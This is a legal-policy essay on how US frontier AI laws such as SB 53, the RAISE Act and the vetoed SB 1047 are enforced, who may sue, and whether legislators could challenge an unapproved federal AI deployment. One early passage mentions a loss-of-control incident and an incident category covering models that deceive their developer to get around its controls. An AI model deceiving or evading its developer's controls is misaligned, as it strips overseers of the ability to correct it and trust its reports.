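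An attorney general who wants an injunction must therefore look to other laws. In California, a breach of SB 53 should count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which provides for injunctions. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve remedies under existing law. But if a company had not published a required report, a judge would most naturally order the company to publish it. After that, there would be little reason to keep the model off the market.

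The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, and it probably cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That uncertainty may help explain why California's attorney general sued under other laws.

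### Publishing a dangerous plan and following it

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A developer must describe how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks, but the law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. According to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

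Suppose that a company's published plan requires its executives to review the safeguards whenever tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A new model fails the tests. The executives meet, decide on thin evidence that the safeguards are good enough, and release the model with a summary of the results. Even if outside experts think the decision reckless, the attorney general has no claim under SB 53, because the company published a plan and followed it.

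If the plan had instead promised to delay any such release until an outside laboratory had confirmed the safeguards, the same decision would have been a violation. Specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, so a developer's lawyers have a reason to recommend vagueness. A developer can also weaken its plan. It must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so a release could come before the explanation.

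Disclosure still has some effect. The company in the example would have to publish a summary of the failed tests or risk a penalty for misleading the public. A family suing for negligence could use the summary to show that the company knew of the danger. The legislature also made voluntary promises enforceable, since a developer that publishes a plan and then ignores it breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong.

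From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act's rules on its plan and disclosures, and the attorney general gets a redacted copy of the report. That would help officials find violations they could not see from outside. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the company's models are safe, and an unfavorable report isn't itself a breach of the act.

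### The whistleblower's claim

California does give one group of private people a claim of their own: "covered employees", whom SB 53 defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not adopt a policy or contract that prevents such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger, but does not have to be right.

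An employee who sues has several advantages over an ordinary plaintiff:

- The employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate and independent reasons.
- A court can grant a temporary injunction on reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from speaking.
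- The injunction stays in force while the developer appeals.
- A successful employee can recover legal fees.

Lawyers differ on how to describe the claim. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls it a private right of action with fee-shifting, while Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees. The narrower reading fits the remedies listed in the statutory section. The difference may matter little in practice, because the section leaves other remedies in place and California's general whistleblower law already lets employees sue for damages.

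The Illinois act contains a similar ban on retaliation and amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect employees who report violations, so they can sue under that law. New York's final act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labor law.

A whistleblower who sues can win back a job but can't stop a release. The claim is valuable because officials may learn of a danger early enough to act. SB 53 covers a fairly small group, since the legislature removed contractors from the bill, and its special protections do not apply to an employee who goes straight to a newspaper.

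### What SB 1047 would have allowed

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Newsom objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

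The drafts differed on what the attorney general could do before anyone was hurt. The summary in the April draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) provided for a civil penalty without mentioning harm. Under that draft, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that had caused no harm, but a court could have ordered a developer to stop using or delete a model only after harm or in response to an imminent threat to public safety.

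The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), largely reversed these conditions. The main penalty now applied only to violations that had caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The clause on injunctions had no such condition. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove enforcement that could begin before harm occurred, and the change partly met that request.

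Critics said the amendment weakened the bill, and it did weaken the penalties. But the August version was arguably better for preventing a disaster, because an injunction, unlike a fine, can keep a model off the market. The attorney general could also have acted before a model existed, because the bill required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before it began training. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would have been harder to use in advance, because the violation was the release itself.

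The penalties were also much larger than those California eventually adopted. A first violation could have cost up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and a later one up to 30 per cent. Since the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would usually have been above $10 million. For a $1 billion model, it would have been $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53.

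California's legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The legislature's 2025 version forbade releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of $10 million or more, according to Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026). The replacement that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, described in Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains neither that ban nor penalties that high.

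### Should private people be able to sue?

In a 2025 paper, the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against private rights of action in AI laws. Opponents of such rights generally argue that companies settle weak claims to avoid the cost of defending them, that much of the money goes to lawyers, and that small firms suffer most. They also say that one public enforcer will apply a vague law more consistently than hundreds of private plaintiffs in different courts.

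Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that plaintiffs need not show any further harm, and in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned their fingers to see their pay records, estimated it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

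Supporters of private suits can cite the same law. Facebook users in Illinois sued the company over facial recognition in 2015 and eventually settled for $650 million. Texas had a similar law, but only its attorney general could enforce it, and the state didn't sue until 2022, seven years after the Illinois users. It settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. An attorney general may also have too few lawyers, or may not want to sue a company that employs many voters.

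Neither side's argument applies easily to frontier AI. The worry about small firms is weak because the penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The worry about inconsistency is more serious, because judges could easily disagree about whether a safety plan adequately describes a company's approach. The other side's fear that officials won't act looks weaker after 2026, when the attorneys general of more than ten states sued OpenAI. But they mostly relied on consumer law and focused on one company, although other developers had disclosed similar incidents.

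It is also unclear who the private plaintiff would be. In the biometric cases, each plaintiff could say that a company had taken their own fingerprint or face scan, but a missing safety plan affects everyone in much the same way. Under *TransUnion*, someone who complained only of a missing plan would probably lack standing in federal court, even if a state had created a claim. State courts could be more receptive.

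Environmental law offers a compromise by letting citizens sue within limits. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must give 60 days' notice before suing a polluter and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. Any penalty goes to the Treasury. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on warnings about dangerous chemicals, has a similar notice period but lets the private plaintiff keep a quarter of the penalty. Businesses have long complained that this encourages lawyers to look for trivial violations. A state that wanted citizens to enforce a frontier AI law could adopt the notice period without giving plaintiffs a share of the penalty, and limit the court to ordering publication.

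Some private enforcement may already be possible in California. SB 53 reserves the civil penalty for the attorney general but doesn't expressly forbid other claims. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court let private plaintiffs base an Unfair Competition Law claim on breaches of a federal banking statute, although Congress had repealed that statute's private right of action. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid because of a false safety report might try the same approach with SB 53. The company would argue that the legislature meant only officials to enforce the act.

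### A voluntary accord and no federal statute

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on very capable AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, September 2026).

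The companies' promises are not legally binding. No statute requires the companies to keep them or sets a penalty for breaking them, and the signatories made no contract that a court could enforce. A resident, a state or the president would therefore have no cause of action if a company dismissed its auditor. Attorney General Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI is different because OpenAI made its commitments in return for his not opposing its reorganization, and he can act if OpenAI breaches them.

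A company could still face enforcement for lying about the accord. If it told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when nobody had, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could call the statement deceptive. If the company is a large developer, the statement might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Either claim would rest on the false statement, so openly withdrawing from the accord would not by itself give grounds for one.

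Congress had passed no comparable law when eight states sued OpenAI in mid-October. Two bills introduced in September 2025 take different approaches. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a federal testing program before deployment, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for not complying. An attorney general would have a simple case against a developer that skipped the tests. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim that injured people and state attorneys general could bring.

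A federal law could reduce enforcement if it replaced state rules with weaker ones. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI called for such rules on 9 September. Their effect would depend heavily on whether states kept the power to sue.

### Developers who sue first

While residents struggle to bring any claim, developers can challenge an AI law before anyone has enforced it. The classic authority is *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967). The Food and Drug Administration had ordered drug companies to print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label, and the companies sued at once. The Supreme Court held that the dispute was ripe because the question was legal and the companies had to choose immediately between paying to change their labels and risking prosecution.

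A developer faces the same choice when a state orders it to publish information. It knows what the law requires, and it will have to spend money or reveal something by a fixed date. As in *Susan B. Anthony List*, it can sue without first breaking the law if the threat of enforcement is credible. A resident who fears the developer's next model cannot point to a similar deadline. Her injury depends on what the model does, who uses it and whether any harm reaches her.

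xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, has used this advantage twice. On 29 December 2025 it sued in federal court in California over AB 2013, three days before the law took effect. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law has no penalty clause of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. xAI argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and leave it guessing how much detail was enough.

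In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed. The company had said in general terms that its datasets were valuable secrets, but had not identified what a summary would reveal to competitors. The preliminary ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI could sue before being penalized, but it still needed specific facts to win an injunction.

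xAI's second suit, in April 2026, challenged a 2024 Colorado law that required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, and it was due to take effect on 30 June. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. The parties then asked the court to put the case on hold, and Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law in the meantime. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the court never decided whether the original was constitutional.

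xAI therefore avoided the Colorado law without winning a ruling. The suit was probably not the only reason, since businesses had been lobbying against the law for two years and the legislature had already postponed it once. But a credible early suit gives a state a reason to reconsider a law before it has protected anyone.

The frontier AI laws are open to the same kind of challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because the law compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state could reply that test results and safety procedures are facts about a product. That reply seems strong for a summary of tests, but weaker for a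 company's judgment about how much danger the public should accept.

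## Legislators who sue over an unauthorised deployment

The American frontier AI laws let a developer release a model without anyone's approval. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI proposed that the federal executive branch should need an act of Congress before it deploys AI in the functions most open to abuse. He relies on penalties to enforce the rule and doesn't discuss who could sue if a president ignored it. Members of Congress would be the obvious plaintiffs, because the president would have bypassed them, but federal courts have usually turned such plaintiffs away.

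### A ban with exceptions that Congress grants

Under the proposal, Congress would first draw up a list of "Protected Use Cases", for which O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. A statute would then ban AI systems from these functions by default. A president who wanted to use one would send Congress a report on the system, its test results, its safeguards and the people allowed to operate it. After negotiating changes, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill that permitted only that deployment. The bill could set an expiry date, or void the approval if the agency dropped a required safeguard. Agencies could develop and test systems without approval, and could use narrow AI tools that pose little threat to liberty.

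O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, partly because they fear prosecution, whereas a developer could build an AI system that always obeys. In his view, if one system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate has to confirm. He also thinks Congress cannot foresee every design choice but can judge a particular system presented to it.

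The proposal avoids the constitutional problem in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), where the Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let a single chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision. The Court reasoned that Congress makes law only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president, and an approval bill would go through those steps. The default also favors Congress, since the ban would stay in force if it did nothing. O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might hold up useful systems, but considers that better than letting the executive automate itself without supervision.

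Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The penalties are modeled on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. But the Justice Department, which belongs to the branch that broke the ban, would decide whether to prosecute. It is not known to have prosecuted anyone under the Antideficiency Act. A later administration could bring charges, but it would usually have only five years to do so, and the outgoing president could pardon the officials. The threat to vendors may be more effective, because a company expects to do business with the next administration too.

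Suppose Congress passed such a law and the Justice Department, without seeking approval, began using a system that searches mortgage applications, purchased data and camera footage for possible crimes. Several kinds of legislator might want a judge to stop it.

### When a vote counts for nothing

The best precedent for legislators who sue is *Coleman v. Miller* (1939). Kansas's senate split 20–20 on ratifying a constitutional amendment on child labor. A tie would ordinarily have defeated the measure, but the lieutenant governor cast a deciding vote in favor. The senators who had voted against it sued, and the Supreme Court held that they had standing because the state had given no effect to votes that would have been enough to defeat ratification. They lost the case, largely because the Court left disputes over ratification to Congress.

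Six members of Congress tried to use this precedent against the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel certain spending and tax items after signing them into law. They had voted against the act, which passed the Senate by 69 votes to 31 and the House by 232 to 177. They sued the day after it took effect, under a provision that expressly allowed "any Member of Congress" to challenge it in court. The six argued that every future vote on a spending bill would mean less, since the president could undo part of the result.

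In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a suit by six members of Congress against the Line Item Veto Act. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the act diluted the power of Congress as a whole and so harmed every member equally. The plaintiffs' votes against the act had not been nullified, because they were counted in full and the plaintiffs lost. The Court read *Coleman v. Miller* (1939) as covering, at most, legislators whose votes were enough to defeat a specific measure that took effect anyway, or to pass one that did not. It also distinguished the case of Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman who lost his own seat and salary when the House refused to seat him in 1967.

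The Court gave other reasons that would matter in a dispute over AI. Past presidents and Congresses had fought over their powers without suing each other. Both chambers opposed the six members' suit. Congress could repeal the act or exempt a spending bill from it, and somebody with an ordinary injury could still challenge it. The syllabus in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases* records that President Clinton used the new power within two months of the ruling. New York City was among those who then sued over the benefits they lost, and the Court struck the act down in June 1998.

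A senator who says that the Justice Department's system weakens Congress is in much the same position as the six members of Congress who sued in Raines v. Byrd. Her best reply is that they objected to a law Congress had passed, whereas she objects to the breach of a law. That strengthens her claim on the merits, but it does not make the injury any more personal to her.

### A whole legislature, and half of one

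A legislature that sues as a body avoids this difficulty. Arizona's voters had transferred the drawing of congressional districts from the legislature to an independent commission, and both chambers voted to sue. In *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the legislature had standing because it had lost a power it claimed under the US Constitution and any district map it passed would have no effect. The legislature lost on the merits by five votes to four.

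A footnote by Ginsburg limits the ruling's value to Congress. She wrote that the Court was not deciding whether Congress could sue the president, because such a suit would raise separation-of-powers concerns that were absent in the Arizona case.

In *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss an appeal that the lower chamber of Virginia's legislature had brought alone. A federal court had found that race shaped 11 of the state's legislative districts unlawfully, and the attorney general had decided not to appeal. The House could not speak for the state because Virginia law gave that job to the attorney general. It also could not sue over an injury to its own powers, because Virginia's constitution gave the power to draw districts to the two chambers together.

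This is awkward for O'Keefe's scheme, in which two chambers would also hold the power to approve a deployment jointly. In response, the US House might cite its own suit over President Trump's border wall. Trump had moved money to the wall after Congress refused most of what he asked for. In *U.S. House of Representatives v. Mnuchin* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that the House could sue alone because the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and each chamber can refuse one. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 2021, after a new administration had stopped the spending, so it is no longer binding.

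An approval law would work the same way, because the ban on a deployment would lift only if both chambers agreed. But a 2015 ruling on the Affordable Care Act weakens the comparison. A federal judge in Washington let the House sue over spending that Congress had never appropriated, but not over the administration's delay in applying part of the act. If a chamber could sue whenever officials departed from a statute, she reasoned, it could sue over almost anything they did. Deploying the Justice Department's unapproved system would break a statute, so under her reasoning the chamber could not sue unless it could also show that the department spent money unlawfully.

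### Members who are refused information

Individual members have done better when they claim a right that a statute gives them personally. No statute gave such a right to the 215 members who sued in *Blumenthal v. Trump* (2020). The Constitution bars a president from accepting certain benefits from foreign governments without Congress's consent, and the members said President Trump had accepted such benefits through his businesses and deprived them of a vote. The D.C. Circuit held that they lacked standing because the power to consent belonged to Congress and they were not a majority of either chamber.

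A member who sued because nobody had asked Congress to approve an AI system would be making almost the same claim. It would not help her if a statute, rather than the Constitution, required approval, since the power to approve would still belong to Congress as a body.

In *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), by contrast, the D.C. Circuit held by two votes to one that members of Congress had standing to sue a federal agency for information. A 1928 statute lets any seven members of the House oversight committee demand information from an agency. A group of them asked about the government's lease of a Washington building to a Trump hotel, and the agency withheld much of what they wanted. The court reasoned that the statute gave the right to the members who asked, and the agency had refused those members. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to review the case, but the members dropped their suit first, and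 the Court vacated the ruling without deciding whether it was right.

The question arose again in a suit over visits to immigration detention centers. Since 2020, Congress has barred the Department of Homeland Security from using its annual funding to prevent a member of Congress from entering a detention facility "for the purpose of conducting oversight". This funding condition does not require members to give notice, although staff may have to give 24 hours. In June 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the department, began requiring seven days' notice from members. Twelve House Democrats, led by Joe Neguse of Colorado, sued after officials turned them away.

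In December 2025, Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the rule in *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. She found two injuries, the refusal of entry and the loss of information about conditions inside. The government argued that any member of Congress could claim the same right, so the injury belonged to Congress as a whole. Cobb compared the plaintiffs to people who request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, who can sue only if their own request is refused, even though anyone may make one.

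On 8 January 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem reissued the rule and told ICE to enforce it only with money from a separate 2025 spending law that did not carry the condition. Cobb suspended that version too, on 2 March, but declined to bar the department from making a new notice rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Must Allow Lawmaker Surprise Visits at Detention Centers*.

The government appealed and asked the appeals court to restore the rule in the meantime. Three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 May, in a one-paragraph order that does not discuss standing (*Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed with the result because the government had not shown that surprise visits caused serious harm, but she wrote separately that the members very likely had no standing. The appeals court scheduled argument for 3 November, before a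 panel that includes only one of those three judges, according to The Dispute Index's *Neguse v. ICE* (2026). No decision had surfaced by early December.

The members have twice persuaded Judge Cobb to suspend the notice rule, and the appeals court has left her latest order in place for now. But the only appellate judge to write about their standing sided against them. Their wins are also fairly limited. A similar win over the Justice Department's system would let a member see it or read its test results, but the department could keep using it.

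### Waiting for Congress to act

Legislators' suits can also fail because they come too early. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought it raised a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was unripe because the Senate had considered a resolution claiming a role in ending treaties but had never taken a final vote on it. He thought the branches had not reached a constitutional impasse and that a few members could not create one by suing.

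A federal judge in Washington took a similar view before the Gulf War. In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), dozens of members asked for an order to stop the first President Bush from attacking Iraq without Congress's approval. Judge Harold Greene rejected the government's argument that courts could never decide such a question. He nevertheless found the dispute unripe for two reasons:

- Congress as a body had not objected, and he would not act for a minority when the majority might be content to let the president decide.
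- The president had not yet committed himself to a war, although hundreds of thousands of troops were in the region or on the way.

Congress voted in January 1991 to authorise the use of force, so the question never came back to Greene.

O'Keefe's statute would partly answer the objection about Congress, because both chambers would have declared in advance that deployments of this kind need their approval. A court could still ask whether Congress objected to this particular deployment. The two chambers could show that they did by passing a concurrent resolution, which cannot be vetoed because it doesn't go to the president. The resolution would not bind the Justice Department, but it would show that the branches disagreed.

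Greene's point about the president would determine how early anyone could sue. Because the proposal lets agencies build and test systems without approval, a suit against a prototype would be premature. The dispute would be ripe once the department switched the system on, and perhaps earlier if it announced a starting date and said it would not ask Congress. Raines gives only limited support for suing early, because although the trial judge held that the claim was ripe before the president had cancelled anything, the Supreme Court dismissed the case on standing without deciding whether he was right.

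Even a vote by one chamber may not be enough for legislators to sue, as *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000) shows. In 1999 President Clinton joined the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia. The House rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2, and a measure authorising the air strikes failed on a 213–213 tie. But the House also refused to order an immediate withdrawal, and Congress funded the campaign. Thirty-one members sued, relying partly on the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute requiring presidents to end hostilities within a fixed period unless Congress approves them.

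In *Campbell v. Clinton*, members of Congress who sued over the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia argued that the president had nullified their votes, as Kansas officials had allegedly done to state legislators in *Coleman*. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because Clinton had not claimed to be acting under the measure that the House defeated. Congress could also have stopped him by passing a law forbidding the operation, cutting off the money or impeaching him.

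*Campbell* is the closest precedent for O'Keefe's scheme, since the War Powers Resolution also requires the president to get approval from Congress. If the Senate voted down the Justice Department's request and the department went ahead, it could say it was relying on another legal power. The senators could reply that it makes little sense to tell Congress to pass a ban when it already has one, especially since a second ban would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber if the president vetoed it. That is a good argument, but the plaintiffs in *Campbell* also had a statute on their side, and Congress could still withhold money.

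### Four possible plaintiffs

A single senator who asked a federal court to switch the system off would almost certainly fail, because her claim would be about Congress's lost opportunity to vote, as in *Blumenthal*. A group of senators large enough to have defeated an approval bill could invoke *Coleman*, but only if the bill had been put to a vote, and even then *Campbell* would be a serious obstacle. It is untested whether 41 senators who had blocked the bill with a filibuster would qualify. A senator could sue for the system's test results if a statute entitled her to see them and the department refused, at least under Judge Cobb's reasoning.

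A committee has a somewhat better claim if its chamber has authorised it to sue. In 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, who refused to testify on the president's instructions. The full D.C. Circuit held in 2020 that the committee had standing because the House had given it the power to compel testimony and the committee itself had been denied the information. A three-judge panel then ruled 2–1 that no statute gave the committee a cause of action. The full court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case, but the parties settled, and McGahn testified in private in June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena.

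A committee that wanted the Justice Department's test results could follow the same course, but could not easily use it to stop the deployment, because the power to approve deployments would belong to Congress, not the committee.

A chamber that had voted to sue would be the strongest federal plaintiff, because it would have the authorisation that the six members in *Raines* lacked and could argue that the department had made the chamber's refusal meaningless. It would still have to persuade a judge that it could sue without the other chamber, and that its complaint went beyond the breach of a statute. If both chambers sued together, the objection from *Bethune-Hill* would not apply, but the question that Ginsburg left open would remain. Politics may be a larger obstacle than the law. A chamber controlled by the president's party would rarely vote to sue, and one controlled by his opponents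 may change hands before the appeals are over.

A state legislature is in a different position because it would usually be defending a law, not attacking a deployment. If a developer challenged a state's frontier AI law in federal court and the attorney general agreed with the developer, the most helpful case for the legislature would be *Berger v. North Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2022). Civil rights groups had challenged North Carolina's voter identification law. The attorney general was defending it on behalf of the state elections board, but the legislature's leaders thought his defence half-hearted. The Supreme Court let them join the case by eight votes to one, because a North Carolina statute expressly authorised them to represent the state's interests.

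The Court did not have to decide whether the leaders had standing, because they were joining a case as defendants. Standing matters if the state loses and the attorney general won't appeal. A legislature with a statute like North Carolina's could probably appeal in the state's name. Without one, a single chamber would lack standing to appeal, as Virginia's House of Delegates did. A state worried about this should settle who can defend its AI law before anyone challenges it.

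Even if legislators took over the defense of a state AI law and won, they might not achieve much, because they could not make a reluctant attorney general enforce it. Only attorneys general can collect the penalties under the state frontier AI laws, and Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the state's law on high-risk AI while xAI's challenge was on hold.

### Wording that would help

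Congress could improve the prospects of a legislative suit when it wrote the approval law. The following clauses, drafted for illustration, take account of the cases above:

1. No officer, employee or contractor of the United States shall deploy a covered AI system in a Protected Use Case unless an Act of Congress has approved that deployment.
2. No funds available to any agency, under this or any other Act, may pay for a deployment that Congress has not approved.
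3. Within seven days of a written request from a Member of Congress, an agency shall give that Member the technical description, test results and record of use of any covered AI system. Each Member holds this right individually and needs no authority from a committee or chamber.
4. A Member whose request an agency refuses, or fails to meet in time, may sue in the United States District Court for the District of Columbia for an order to comply.
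5. Either House may by resolution sue in that court to stop a deployment that violates clause 1 or 2.
6. Any person whose records a system has searched in violation of clause 1 may sue for the same order.

Clause 2 lets a chamber frame its case as a challenge to unlawful spending, the kind of case in which the House has had the most success. The words "any other Act" are meant to prevent a repeat of Noem's attempt to enforce the notice rule with money from another source. They would not stop a later Congress from expressly funding an unapproved system.

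The third clause responds to Judge Rao, who doubted that the detention condition created any personal right. She pointed out that the condition restricts what the department may do with its money and never says that members may enter. The words "shall give" impose the duty directly. The clause also omits the word "oversight", because Rao relied on it to conclude that members were exercising a power of Congress. Because the right as drafted belongs to all 535 voting members, Congress would need an exception or special handling for classified material.

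Clause 5 gives a legislative chamber the cause of action that two judges thought the Judiciary Committee lacked. Clause 6 may be the most useful for stopping a deployment, because a person whose records the government has searched has an injury that does not depend on holding office. New York City successfully challenged the line-item veto a year after six legislators had failed, which suggests that such an injury is a stronger basis for suing.

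### The separation-of-powers objection

Rao's statement in the detention case sets out the main objection to clauses 3 to 5. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and investigating the executive is part of that power. A member who inspects a facility or demands a document uses Congress's power on behalf of constituents and has no private claim to it. On this view, Congress cannot turn that power into a personal right by statute, however carefully drafted, just as it could not give the six members standing by writing into the Line Item Veto Act that they could sue.

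She also relied on history. Presidents and legislators have quarrelled over information since the early republic and have mostly settled these disputes by bargaining. If judges decided them, each side would have less reason to compromise, and the courts would be drawn into conflicts between the elected branches.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) raises a further objection to Clause 5. The Supreme Court held that suing to enforce a law on the public's behalf is a job for the executive, and that Congress may not give it to officials whom legislators appoint. A chamber that sued to enforce the ban could appear to be doing the executive's job, so it would have to argue that it was protecting its own share of the power to approve.

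The objection is least convincing when applied to information. Adam Clayton Powell's claim to his seat came only from his office, yet the Supreme Court treated the loss as personal to him. Rao can answer that Powell lost a salary and a seat to which voters had elected him, while a member who can't see a test report loses only a means of doing the job. But the Freedom of Information Act lets ordinary people sue for records by proving little more than a refusal. It would be strange if Congress could give that right to any member of the public but not to its own members. One way around the dispute is to give the right in clause 3 to everyone, at least for material that is safe to publish, so that a senator would sue as a citizen.

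The argument against a member suing to stop the deployment itself is much stronger. The Court recognised in a *Raines* footnote that there is less risk of conflict with the legislative branch when Congress has decided to let particular people sue, which helps legislators a little. But the footnote begins with the rule that Congress cannot remove the Constitution's standing requirements by statute.

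### What legislators can do without suing

Congress can stop a deployment more reliably by refusing to fund it than by suing, and it has to pass spending bills every year. It can also hold hearings, and a senator can delay the president's nominees until the department answers her questions. Any member can ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine a system, though the office gives priority to requests from committees. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with its own technical staff, because members would otherwise depend on the executive's account of what a system does.

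Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party normally controls them, so a minority that objects to a deployment may be unable to issue one. Subpoenas are also hard to enforce against federal officials. A chamber can hold an official in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department has generally refused to prosecute officials who were following a president's claim of privilege. Either chamber can in theory detain someone who defies it, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

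A subpoena to the vendor may work better. The company that supplied the Justice Department's system would have its own copies of the contract, the technical documents and probably the test results. A federal statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a private company, though not against officials acting in their official capacity. The administration could object that some of the material was classified or privileged. A company facing a contempt order, and possible criminal penalties for helping with an illegal deployment, would still have more reason to cooperate than the officials who ordered the system.

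## Challenging a federal agency's clearance or use of a model

In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a framework for reviewing frontier AI models before their release, and it kept the text secret. People outside Congress who object to an agency's decision about a model would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), as the opponents of the modified bacteria did in the 1980s. They do not need a separate private right of action to do so. But the APA covers only some decisions, and the plaintiff still needs standing and a ripe dispute.

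### A voluntary framework with pressure behind it

President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process. A developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and officials would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

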